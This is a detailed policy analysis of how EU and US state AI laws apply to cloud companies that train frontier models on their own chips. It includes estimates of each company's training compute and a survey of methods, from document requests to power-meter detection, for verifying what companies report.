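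If the Act covers the model, the company must test it, secure it and report incidents, as well as give the notice. It would also have to publish a summary of the training content for a model it never announced, and the model would belong on the Commission's public list. A company that wanted to keep the model's existence secret would therefore have a strong motive to prefer the literal reading.

Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to learn less than this about internal models. Companies that sign the Code of Practice submit a detailed report on each model when they place it on the market, so for a purely internal model, they write, the Commission would mainly get the company's general safety framework and any incident reports. This is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the recital 97 route, because if internal use counts as placing on the market under the Act, a signatory arguably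 owes the detailed report too.

The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified, but this power applies to general-purpose models. A company that relied on the research exclusion would argue that its model wasn't a general-purpose model, so the power would not settle the dispute.

### The federal rule and another federal bill

The rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 would have avoided this argument, because a training run would have triggered the notice whether or not the company released the model. The hyperscaler would have had to give notice in 2026, before training began.

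The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would oblige developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying systems that don't comply. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on a model that stays inside the company. Officials would also have to know about the model before they could request anything.

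### Giving access to customers or evaluators

Suppose that in October 2027 the hyperscaler lets ten selected customers use the model through its cloud service. This is deployment under the California and New York laws, since neither sets a minimum number of users. The company must publish a transparency report by the time the first customer gets access, so even a very private offer requires it to disclose the model on its website.

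In the EU, Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) lists first availability through an API or a cloud service among the Commission's examples of placing on the market. Once the company offers the model to one customer in the EU, it can no longer rely on the research exclusion. When the notice is due could still be disputed. On the literal reading, the two weeks would start when the company decided to offer the model in Europe. A company that decided on 1 September would have until 15 September, eight months later than one that had intended to sell the same model from the start. That reading would give a hyperscaler a reason to leave its release plans open as long as it can.

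Both states' definitions of "deploy" exclude making a model available to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. The hyperscaler could therefore give the weights to an outside testing laboratory without owing a transparency report. It could not safely rely on this exclusion to give 500 customers a "research preview" if most of them used the model for their ordinary work, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the access, not the name of the programme. In both cases, the hyperscaler would still owe the framework, the summaries and the incident reports.

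The AI Act has no matching exception for models. It says that some "testing in real-world conditions" does not count as placing on the market, but this applies only to AI systems and only under conditions set elsewhere in the Act. A laboratory that tests a model for its developer is probably not using it "on the Union market", so giving the laboratory access should not by itself trigger the duty to notify. If the Dublin engineers' use has already triggered that duty, the laboratory's access does not change this.

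### Releasing a smaller model made from the internal one

The hyperscaler could also keep the large model and release a small one distilled from it. Suppose the small model, like the distilled one described earlier, takes 7 × 10^24 operations, including those that generate its training text. That is far below the threshold in California and New York, so the hyperscaler would owe no transparency report for it. It would owe none for the large model either, because customers never get access to that model.

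That result could change if the company instead makes the small model by cutting weights out of a large one and retraining what remains. This is arguably a material modification of a "preceding foundation model". If so, both states would add the original 3 × 10^26 operations to the small model's total, and its release would require a transparency report, even though customers might not be able to tell the two products apart.

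In the EU, the distilled model is below the threshold too. The company owes the ordinary duties for general-purpose models when it releases the distilled model, but doesn't have to notify the Commission unless that model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the release weakens any claim that the company uses the large model for purely internal processes, since a product on sale now depends on the large model's output.

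The Commission might first hear of the large model through the company's report on its successor. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory's report on a new model must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop that model over the following six months, including any plans to use other AI models to do so. If the hyperscaler released the successor in early 2028 and still planned to use the old model to improve it, the company should disclose that plan in the report. This would be about a year after the old model's training began.

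## Which hyperscalers are covered today, and what have they published?

Google almost certainly has duties under the EU, California and New York laws. Microsoft's largest model is very probably over the EU threshold but probably under the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Amazon's newest model may be close to the EU threshold. If Microsoft and Amazon have stayed below the state threshold and don't plan to exceed it, they have no duties under the state laws, however large their data centres. None of the three companies appears to publish operation counts for its current models, so these assessments depend on outside estimates.

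### What the public estimates can show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, has published the best-known list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The list has 33 entries and uses data up to mid-2025. Two entries have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, from the company now called SpaceXAI (4.6 × 10^26), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate).

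These figures contradict Brookings' claim that SB 53's threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Brookings also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the five to eight companies under the law, but the law would apply to none of them if no model had crossed the threshold and no company were planning one that would.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch often infers it from the model's test scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

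No Microsoft or Amazon model is on the list. Epoch searched Microsoft's releases exhaustively, so in mid-2025 Microsoft probably had no publicly known model of its own above 10^25. Epoch did not search Amazon's releases exhaustively, so Amazon's absence is weaker evidence. Both companies have since released larger or newer models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 by 2026.

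### Google

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs. Epoch estimates that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, but thinks both probably exceeded 10^25, given their performance and the computing available to Google.

There is no good public estimate of the compute used to train Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. In the newsletter *The Memo*, lifearchitect (2025) notes that Google keeps the details confidential and guesses that the model was trained on 100 trillion tokens. With that much data, training would have exceeded 10^26 operations if the model had more than about 167 billion active parameters. That size is plausible for a flagship model, but the calculation relies on a guessed token count.

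A comparison with Grok-3 is stronger evidence that Google is covered. The American threshold is less than a quarter of Grok-3's estimated compute. Google has released several generations of models since Grok-3 came out in early 2025, and it would be very surprising if none of them had crossed the threshold. Google's revenue is also far above $500 million, so it is almost certainly a large frontier developer in California, and will be one in New York from January.

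Google has published a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024, as well as model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's design, uses and test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the pre-training data as a large collection of web documents, text, code, images, audio and video, which is far too general for anyone to work out an operation count. Gemini 3 Pro came out before California's SB 53 took effect, so Google did not have to publish a transparency report for its original release. It must publish one for any new or substantially modified frontier model it has deployed since 1 January 2026.

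Google has also published the summary of training content that the EU requires from every provider. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names Google Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as the provider of the Gemini 3 Pro family. An Irish provider needs no authorised representative, and Google might argue that only the subsidiary's turnover should count toward a fine.

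The summary is marked as version 1 and was last updated on 2 July 2026. Providers must publish this summary when the model reaches the market, so if no earlier version existed, Google was more than seven months late.

Google also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model, which makes it hard for Google to claim the EU's extra time for older models. It adds that each later model in the family is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that Google should count the compute used for those models toward Gemini 3 Pro's total.

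### Does Microsoft cross the American threshold?

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, which does not make it the developer of those models. It also trains its own models under the name MAI.

Microsoft has published enough about one of its models to calculate the pre-training compute. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's June technical report on a reasoning model, gives 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, 30% below the European threshold. Microsoft used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in a cluster that it operates itself. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, thinks the site was probably in Arizona.

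That total leaves out reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps. Another 3 × 10^24 operations would take the model over the European threshold of 10^25. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. It is unclear whether the Commission would count the training of all three. MAI-Thinking-1 could therefore be on either side of the European threshold, but it is far below the American one.

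MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026, is much larger. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

Each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 5.3 × 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would have taken 76% utilisation, well above the normal range. But the chips are twice as fast in 8-bit format, so 38% would have been enough.

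MAI-Base-2's size suggests that its training stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold with 80 billion active parameters, Microsoft would have needed about 208 trillion tokens, or 2,600 per active parameter. Microsoft AI wrote in June that its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, training MAI-Base-2 would have taken between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

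Pre-training therefore very probably took MAI-Base-2 past 10^25 but probably not to 10^26. Reinforcement learning could still bring the total to 10^26, since California and New York count it too, and Microsoft would already be a frontier developer if it *intended* to use that much compute. A slightly longer run would also be enough. At 40% utilisation, the same 16,000 chips would reach 10^26 in about 72 days, so Microsoft could cross the threshold with its next model without building anything new.

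The announcement came after pre-training had finished, so a 38-day run must have started by about 7 September. If Microsoft planned to sell the model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission by about 21 September at the latest, more than three weeks before the announcement. On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models, including the coding model MAI Code 2 (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). If any of these builds on MAI-Base-2, Microsoft must count the base model's compute towards the new model's total.

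Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute. By November his claim was weaker. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he placed MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text. Microsoft stands to gain from such comparisons, but if Suleyman is even roughly right, it can build a model close to one of OpenAI's recent ones and have no legal duties to California for it.

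### Microsoft's documents against California's list

Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026 to take account of the EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Microsoft is not yet a frontier developer, it published the framework voluntarily, and California could not penalise the company under SB 53 for breaking the promises in the framework.

SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects.

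| Subject under SB 53 | Microsoft's approach |
|---|---|
| Recognised standards and good practice | Cites NIST, ISO and SOC 2 standards and the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Four risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy; none yet for loss of control or manipulation |
| Mitigations | Must bring the risk down to medium or low; otherwise Microsoft pauses development and deployment |
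| Review before release or extensive internal use | Executives approve deployment; no separate decision on internal use |
| Outside assessors | Used as appropriate to the risk, sometimes only to review internal tests |
| Updates, and what counts as a substantial modification | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days; fine-tuning is substantial above a third of the base model's compute |
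| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, restricted access and simulated attacks at high risk; measures for critical risk still need work |
| Critical safety incidents | Investigation, and reports to regulators as appropriate; no deadlines |
| Internal governance | Executive sign-off, internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting |
| Risk from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Tests during and after pre-training; no section on internal use |

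Some of this is quite specific. For example, a model reaches "high" risk for biological and similar weapons if it meaningfully helps a moderately skilled person develop and deliver a known threat. One test for autonomy is whether the model can complete a range of general tasks that would each take a person several days.

Microsoft's framework is weakest on internal use and loss of control. It defines loss of control as something that happens "when deployed", and Microsoft is still researching how to test for it and how much of this risk to accept. Yet a model evading its developer's control is one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, and this could happen before any customer has access. Microsoft does test models during pre-training, after each main stage, and at least every six months, so most testing for dangerous capabilities happens before release. But this schedule doesn't explain who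 decides whether Microsoft's own engineers may start using a model, or on what evidence.

Microsoft runs its first round of tests on any model that is "in scope for frontier model requirements" under laws such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and on models that it substantially fine-tunes. A model below 10^25 FLOP may therefore fall outside both Microsoft's framework and the laws' heaviest duties. MAI-Thinking-1 may be an example, although Microsoft did carry out internal and independent red-teaming on it.

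California would not require a transparency report for MAI-Thinking-1, but Microsoft's documents would satisfy much of the list. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's page in the company's online catalogue, covers the following items:

- **Website and contact:** the catalogue is public, and the technical report has an email address for questions.
- **Release date:** the version carries the date 1 June 2026.
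- **Languages and kinds of output:** text only; Microsoft warns customers that it has not systematically tested languages outside a stated list.
- **Intended uses:** coding, financial modelling and other complex reasoning.
- **Restrictions:** no use as the sole basis for legal, medical, employment or similar decisions.

Microsoft's documents are a weaker match for the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires from large frontier developers. The technical report has relevant sections on safety evaluations and independent red-teaming, but general safety testing doesn't necessarily cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

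The public can calculate MAI Thinking 1's pre-training compute only because Microsoft's researchers chose to publish the model's size and token count. Microsoft, the model's provider, did not give the training time in its *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*, where the entry reads "The provider has not supplied this information."

### Amazon

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a software engineering model whose weights anyone can download (Amazon, 2026). It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have disclosed how much compute or how many tokens it used for training. It presumably trained Ergo in its own data centres.

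Amazon's Ergo is probably near or above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. It would have crossed that threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens. Microsoft used slightly more than that for the smaller MAI-Thinking-1, and that many tokens would put Ergo at 1.1 × 10^25 before any reinforcement learning. It seems very unlikely that Ergo crossed 10^26 in pre-training, because Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, or 5,500 for each active parameter.

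Amazon's own results are mixed on whether Ergo could count as a model with systemic risk on capability alone. On a public coding test called DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. But on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored only 20.5%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Ergo trails so far on long tasks that it doesn't clearly match the most advanced models, so the operation count probably matters more.

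The compute count also affects whether Amazon can use the Act's open-source exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk. *Ergo*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, describes the licence as Amazon's own and not a standard open-source one. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines disqualify licences with commercial restrictions. Amazon could therefore lose the exemption because of the licence terms, the compute or both.

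Amazon's other main model family is Nova. Its training compute also appears to be undisclosed, and no public estimate puts a Nova model above 10^26 operations. On present evidence, Amazon is probably not a frontier developer under California or New York law, though an unannounced training run could change that.

Amazon has nevertheless published much of what a frontier developer would have to publish. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, released for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it commits to protocols meant to ensure that its models do not expose capabilities that could create severe risks. It then reported on its evaluation of Nova Premier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a second evaluation. The paper appeared in January, although the model had been on sale since early December.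 If SB 53 had applied, Amazon would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day it released the model.

Amazon also filed a voluntary report on Nova, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Amazon told researchers for Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* that it acquires Nova's training data through licensing, web crawling, human annotation and synthetic generation. The compute used to generate any private synthetic data would count toward the European threshold.

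### The Chinese cloud companies

ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all sell cloud computing and train their own models. Epoch puts two of these models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25). It rates both estimates as high-precision because the developers published parameter counts and dataset sizes. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips. The estimate for Pangu Ultra is only 10% above the threshold, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

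Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, but it has since released much newer models. No reliable public figure exists for the largest current models of any of the five companies, and no public evidence establishes that any of these models has crossed 10^26 operations.

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover a chatbot sold only in China, but downloadable weights are harder to keep out of Europe, and Alibaba has released the weights of many models. Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra date from before August 2025, so even if their developers had offered them in the EU by then, they would not have to comply until August 2027.

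### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. None of the five Chinese companies was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," according to PPC Land. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act.

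Microsoft signed, so it would owe the AI Office a report on MAI-Base-2, or on a product built from it, even if California required nothing. The public can't confirm whether any of the three American cloud companies has submitted its reports. None of the companies discussed here appears to have said that it notified the Commission about a particular model, and there is still no official list.

### The review of training-data summaries

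The EU requires a public summary of training content even for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so Microsoft and Amazon must publish summaries for their smaller models too. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for these summaries as enforcement began.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group had found 39 public summaries by 7 August 2026 and graded 38 of them. It judged that another 20 models should have had a summary but didn't, not counting older models whose providers have until 2027. The group based its criteria on the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. It grades each part of a summary, such as the parts on scraped data and user data, on qualities that include clarity, completeness and correctness, then gives overall grades for transparency and usefulness.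 Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The results for hyperscalers were mixed:

- **Google** had published summaries, but on a separate page that the researchers found more or less by accident. They objected that it used one document for a whole family of models with significant differences.
- **Microsoft** used vague wording, such as that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell whether it did so for a particular model.
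- **Amazon** had no summary that the group could find for Nova 2, released on 2 December 2025, according to its entry AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*.
- **Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei** had none that it could find either. MiniMax, which is not a cloud company, was the only Chinese developer with one.

The figure of 20 is preliminary. AIAL found the existing summaries very hard to locate, so it may have missed some, and the count depends on what it treats as a separate model. Google has a reasonable defence on how its models are counted. If later Gemini 3 Pro models are updates of the first, they count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines, and one summary that Google keeps up to date might be enough. AIAL's complaint is stronger where the differences between models affect the training data, because a copyright holder then can't tell which model used a particular work.

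The evidence against Amazon is simpler. Nova 2 was a new model, released four months after the duty began, and eight months later researchers looked for its summary and could not find one.

Even a complete and accurate set of summaries would not show which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission's template asks for the approximate amount of training data but not for the number of operations used in training.

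### Company by company

Meta and SpaceXAI also train on their own hardware, and the table includes them for comparison. SpaceXAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer because of Grok-3. Epoch's largest training compute estimate for Meta is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a preliminary figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. "State laws" means SB 53 now and the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. The EU column assumes the company offers the model in Europe.

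| Company and model | Training compute | EU systemic-risk duties (10^25) | State laws (10^26) | Published or signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed; no reliable estimate | Yes, almost certainly | Very probably | Framework, model cards, EU summary; signed the Code |
| Microsoft, MAI-Base-2 | About 2–5 × 10^25 before reinforcement learning | Yes, very probably | Uncertain; probably not yet | Framework, technical report on an earlier model, EU summary; signed the Code |
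| Amazon, Ergo | Undisclosed; perhaps about 10^25 | Uncertain | Probably not | Framework, evaluations of Nova; no EU summary found for Nova 2; signed the Code |
| ByteDance, Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Above the threshold; due August 2027 if already on the EU market | No for this model; newer ones uncertain | Not on the Code's 2025 list |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Just above the threshold; due August 2027 if already on the EU market | No for this model; newer ones uncertain | No EU summary found; not on the Code's 2025 list |
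| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, current models | Undisclosed | Uncertain | Uncertain | No EU summaries found; not on the Code's 2025 list |
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | Above the threshold | No on this estimate; newer models uncertain | Framework; refused to sign the Code |
| SpaceXAI, Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above the threshold; due August 2027 for this model | Yes | Framework, EU summary for Grok; signed the safety chapter only |

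## Who can check what a company says about training on its own hardware?

When a laboratory rents chips, the cloud company keeps separate records of how many the laboratory used, for how long and at what price, but a hyperscaler that trains in its own data centres holds all of those records itself. Most of the ways an official could check the hyperscaler's figure for the computing it used either rely on the company's own files or show only how much computing it could have done.

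### Two sets of records, or one

Heim and colleagues studied what cloud companies record about their customers, partly by interviewing six of the companies. For billing, the companies log the hardware a customer orders and the hours of use, which the customer can hardly falsify. To keep the machines running, they measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some also log how heavily each chip is used. They don't normally see the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that cloud companies already collect the main data a regulator would need.

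A laboratory that rents 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If it reports training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, an official who sees the rental bill has reason to ask about the rest. The bill doesn't prove the report false, since the laboratory may have used the remaining operations for experiments or for serving its users.

The cloud company may also be able to tell what kind of work the chips were doing. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on the records of earlier jobs could tell apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

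When a hyperscaler trains on its own chips, nobody outside the company has a copy of the training records. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers, would not change that. It defines a customer as someone who contracts with a cloud provider to create or maintain an account, and a company that trains on its own machines signs no such contract.

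A hyperscaler's suppliers each know something about its computing capacity, but none of them knows what it does with the chips once they are running. The electricity utility knows how much power a site draws, and Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to each large buyer. Google designs its own chips but relies on others to manufacture them, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

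A regulator has to find out whether the operation count a company reports is right and whether the company has done a large training run that it didn't report, but few checks are good at both.

| Check | Can it reveal an unreported run? | Can it test a reported count? | Who can use it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents (Article 91) | Only if the Commission has a reason to ask | Yes, against the company's own logs | European Commission |
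| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | No | No | European Commission |
| Inspection under the Defense Production Act | Yes, at a site that officials choose | Yes | US Commerce Department, if the power is still in force |
| Reports on large clusters | No, but they show who could have done one | Only as an upper limit | Nobody; the proposed rule never took effect |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Sometimes | Employees, with uneven protection |
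| Satellite images and permits | No, but they show where one could happen | Only as an upper limit | Anyone |
| Power meter outside the company's control | Probably | No | Nobody, unless the company agrees |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor sees all chip use | Yes, against the company's own logs | Whoever the company hires |

### Documents and model evaluations in the EU

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could ask a hyperscaler for records of which chips were assigned to which jobs, the logs of a particular run and the calculation behind the operation count. A false answer can lead to a fine. The company could in theory doctor its logs, but it would have to make its job records, power readings and maintenance records match. Requesting several kinds of record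 is therefore a better test than requesting one.

Article 91 lets the Commission question a model's provider but not the provider's suppliers. When a laboratory trains on rented hardware, the Commission would therefore have to ask the laboratory for its cloud bills. A hyperscaler is easier to check in this respect, because it holds the data-centre records itself and the Commission can get them with a single request. This advantage may shrink if the provider is a subsidiary, such as Google Ireland Limited, and the records belong to its American parent.

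Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Evaluation is a good way to find out what a model can do, though it reveals little about how much compute was used to train it. An evaluator who could examine the weights could count the parameters, but the usual formula for training compute also needs the number of training tokens, which the weights don't record.

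In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company that sells the model in Europe therefore has a strong reason to answer questions about it, more so than a company that only uses the model internally.

Neither article authorises the Commission's staff to inspect a data centre, so both powers work well for a hyperscaler's flagship model but badly for one the company has never mentioned.

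### Inspections and cluster reports in the United States

American officials have had a stronger power on paper. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows them to inspect a company's premises and records, so they could compare the logs with the machines. The section applies to any person, so they could also get evidence from outside the company by questioning the hyperscaler's chip supplier or electricity utility.

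The Commerce Department has used the section for AI only to send out a questionnaire. Heim and colleagues think it is better suited to assessing American industry than to supervising it. It creates no ongoing channel for information, and they saw no clear way to check whether companies had complied. Any new inspection would also depend on Congress having renewed the section.

Reports on large clusters would have given officials an upper limit on what a company could train. The smallest cluster covered by the proposed federal rule could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, three times the American threshold for a model. But the owner might have used that time to run models for customers rather than train one. Because owners write these reports themselves, Heim and colleagues would add spot checks and a registry of chip sales that would let officials compare the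 chips a company declares with the chips it bought.

The EU already collects similar information for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues describe a directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and installed power. It covers a hyperscaler's own sites in Europe but not those in the United States, and an annual energy total doesn't separate training from other work.

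Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives officials a routine right to inspect training records. A state attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation but needs some reason to open one, and California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that even subpoenas produced little. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents but not the usage logs that would show how many operations it took to train a model, so a hyperscaler could delete those logs before anybody asked for them.

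In its annual review of definitions, California must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but the review can lead only to recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are unusually valuable when a company owns its hardware, because an employee can reveal a training run that no official suspects. Employees can also support a company's claims about AI development, and the United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection as a way for them to do so credibly.

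California gives its strongest whistleblower protection only to "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. This group seldom includes the people who allocate chips or maintain data centres. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. If the company retaliates, they can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

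The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection. This affects workers at outside firms that run a hyperscaler's data centers. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a technician who knows that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and reports that the company released it without a transparency report, because that violates SB 53. The general law may not protect a technician who reveals a model that the company keeps for internal use.

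SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A contractor could use that channel to report incidents but not training runs, and would have no protection against losing the contract. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act and also protects contractors' staff, but it probably would not help a technician in an American data centre.

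Even a well-protected whistleblower may know only some of the relevant facts. Someone who assigns chips knows how many a project used and for how long, but may not know whether the project produced one model or five. A researcher may know the number of training tokens but not the hardware. An official would want to hear from both but cannot arrange for either to come forward.

### Satellite images and power meters

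Large data centres are hard to hide, so satellite images can be used to check where they are without relying on company disclosures or public lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that companies choose which sites to disclose and that public lists vary in accuracy.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a building's computing power from a photograph. Researchers count the cooling units and fans outside and calculate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, so this gives a rough estimate of their power use. They divide that estimate by the power each chip needs, using data on which chips the company has bought. Building permits and company statements help correct the result.

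Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's sites in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the real figure is probably between 170 and 330 megawatts. If all those chips trained one model at 40% utilisation in 8-bit format, they would pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about a week. A 1.4-fold error in the number of chips would change that to five or ten days, so Google could cross the threshold there in either case.

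It may not have done so. Epoch thinks the site contains four types of Google chip, which makes a single job across all of them unlikely. The user of a site is also often hard to identify from outside, and Epoch marks its guess that Google DeepMind uses this one as "speculative". Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

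Estimates of a particular model's training compute are much less precise than estimates of a building's power. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses three grades of confidence, for which the true figure should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate 90% of the time. At the middle grade, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 therefore has a 90% range from 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold, to 5 × 10^26, five times the American one. The best grade usually requires the developer to have published the important details, so outside estimates tend to be less reliable for developers that disclose little, where they are most needed.

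Electricity use could reveal more than a photograph does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, large training runs draw unusually high and steady power, but so do climate simulations and some financial modelling. In April 2026 it reported finding no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A site's electricity supply can also be a poor guide to how much computing it does. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) quotes a grid planner who doesn't know how much power a facility claiming 100 megawatts will actually use.

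Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a regular pattern in electricity use rather than measuring total consumption. During training, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Serving users produces no such pattern. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from a five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

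This result is promising for data centres that a hyperscaler owns, because an inspector could clamp the meter onto an input cable without having to trust the company's software. But Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data, not measurements from a working data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a day of five-minute recordings would produce about three false alarms, so an inspector would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. The meter can detect that training is under way but can't measure how many operations it has used. None of the four regimes requires a company to let anyone install one.

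### Would a report from the cloud division help?

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for a second source of information, building on the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed. A cloud company could compare a customer's declaration with its own usage records and report only mismatches to the government, or answer officials' questions about a particular run, much as tax authorities audit selected returns. Because the records already exist, the extra cost should be modest.

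According to the paper, this might fail at a hyperscaler. When the compute provider and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. For these cases the paper recommends extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term it suggests rules to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of their customers, which governments could make a condition of an operating licence or of access to advanced chips.

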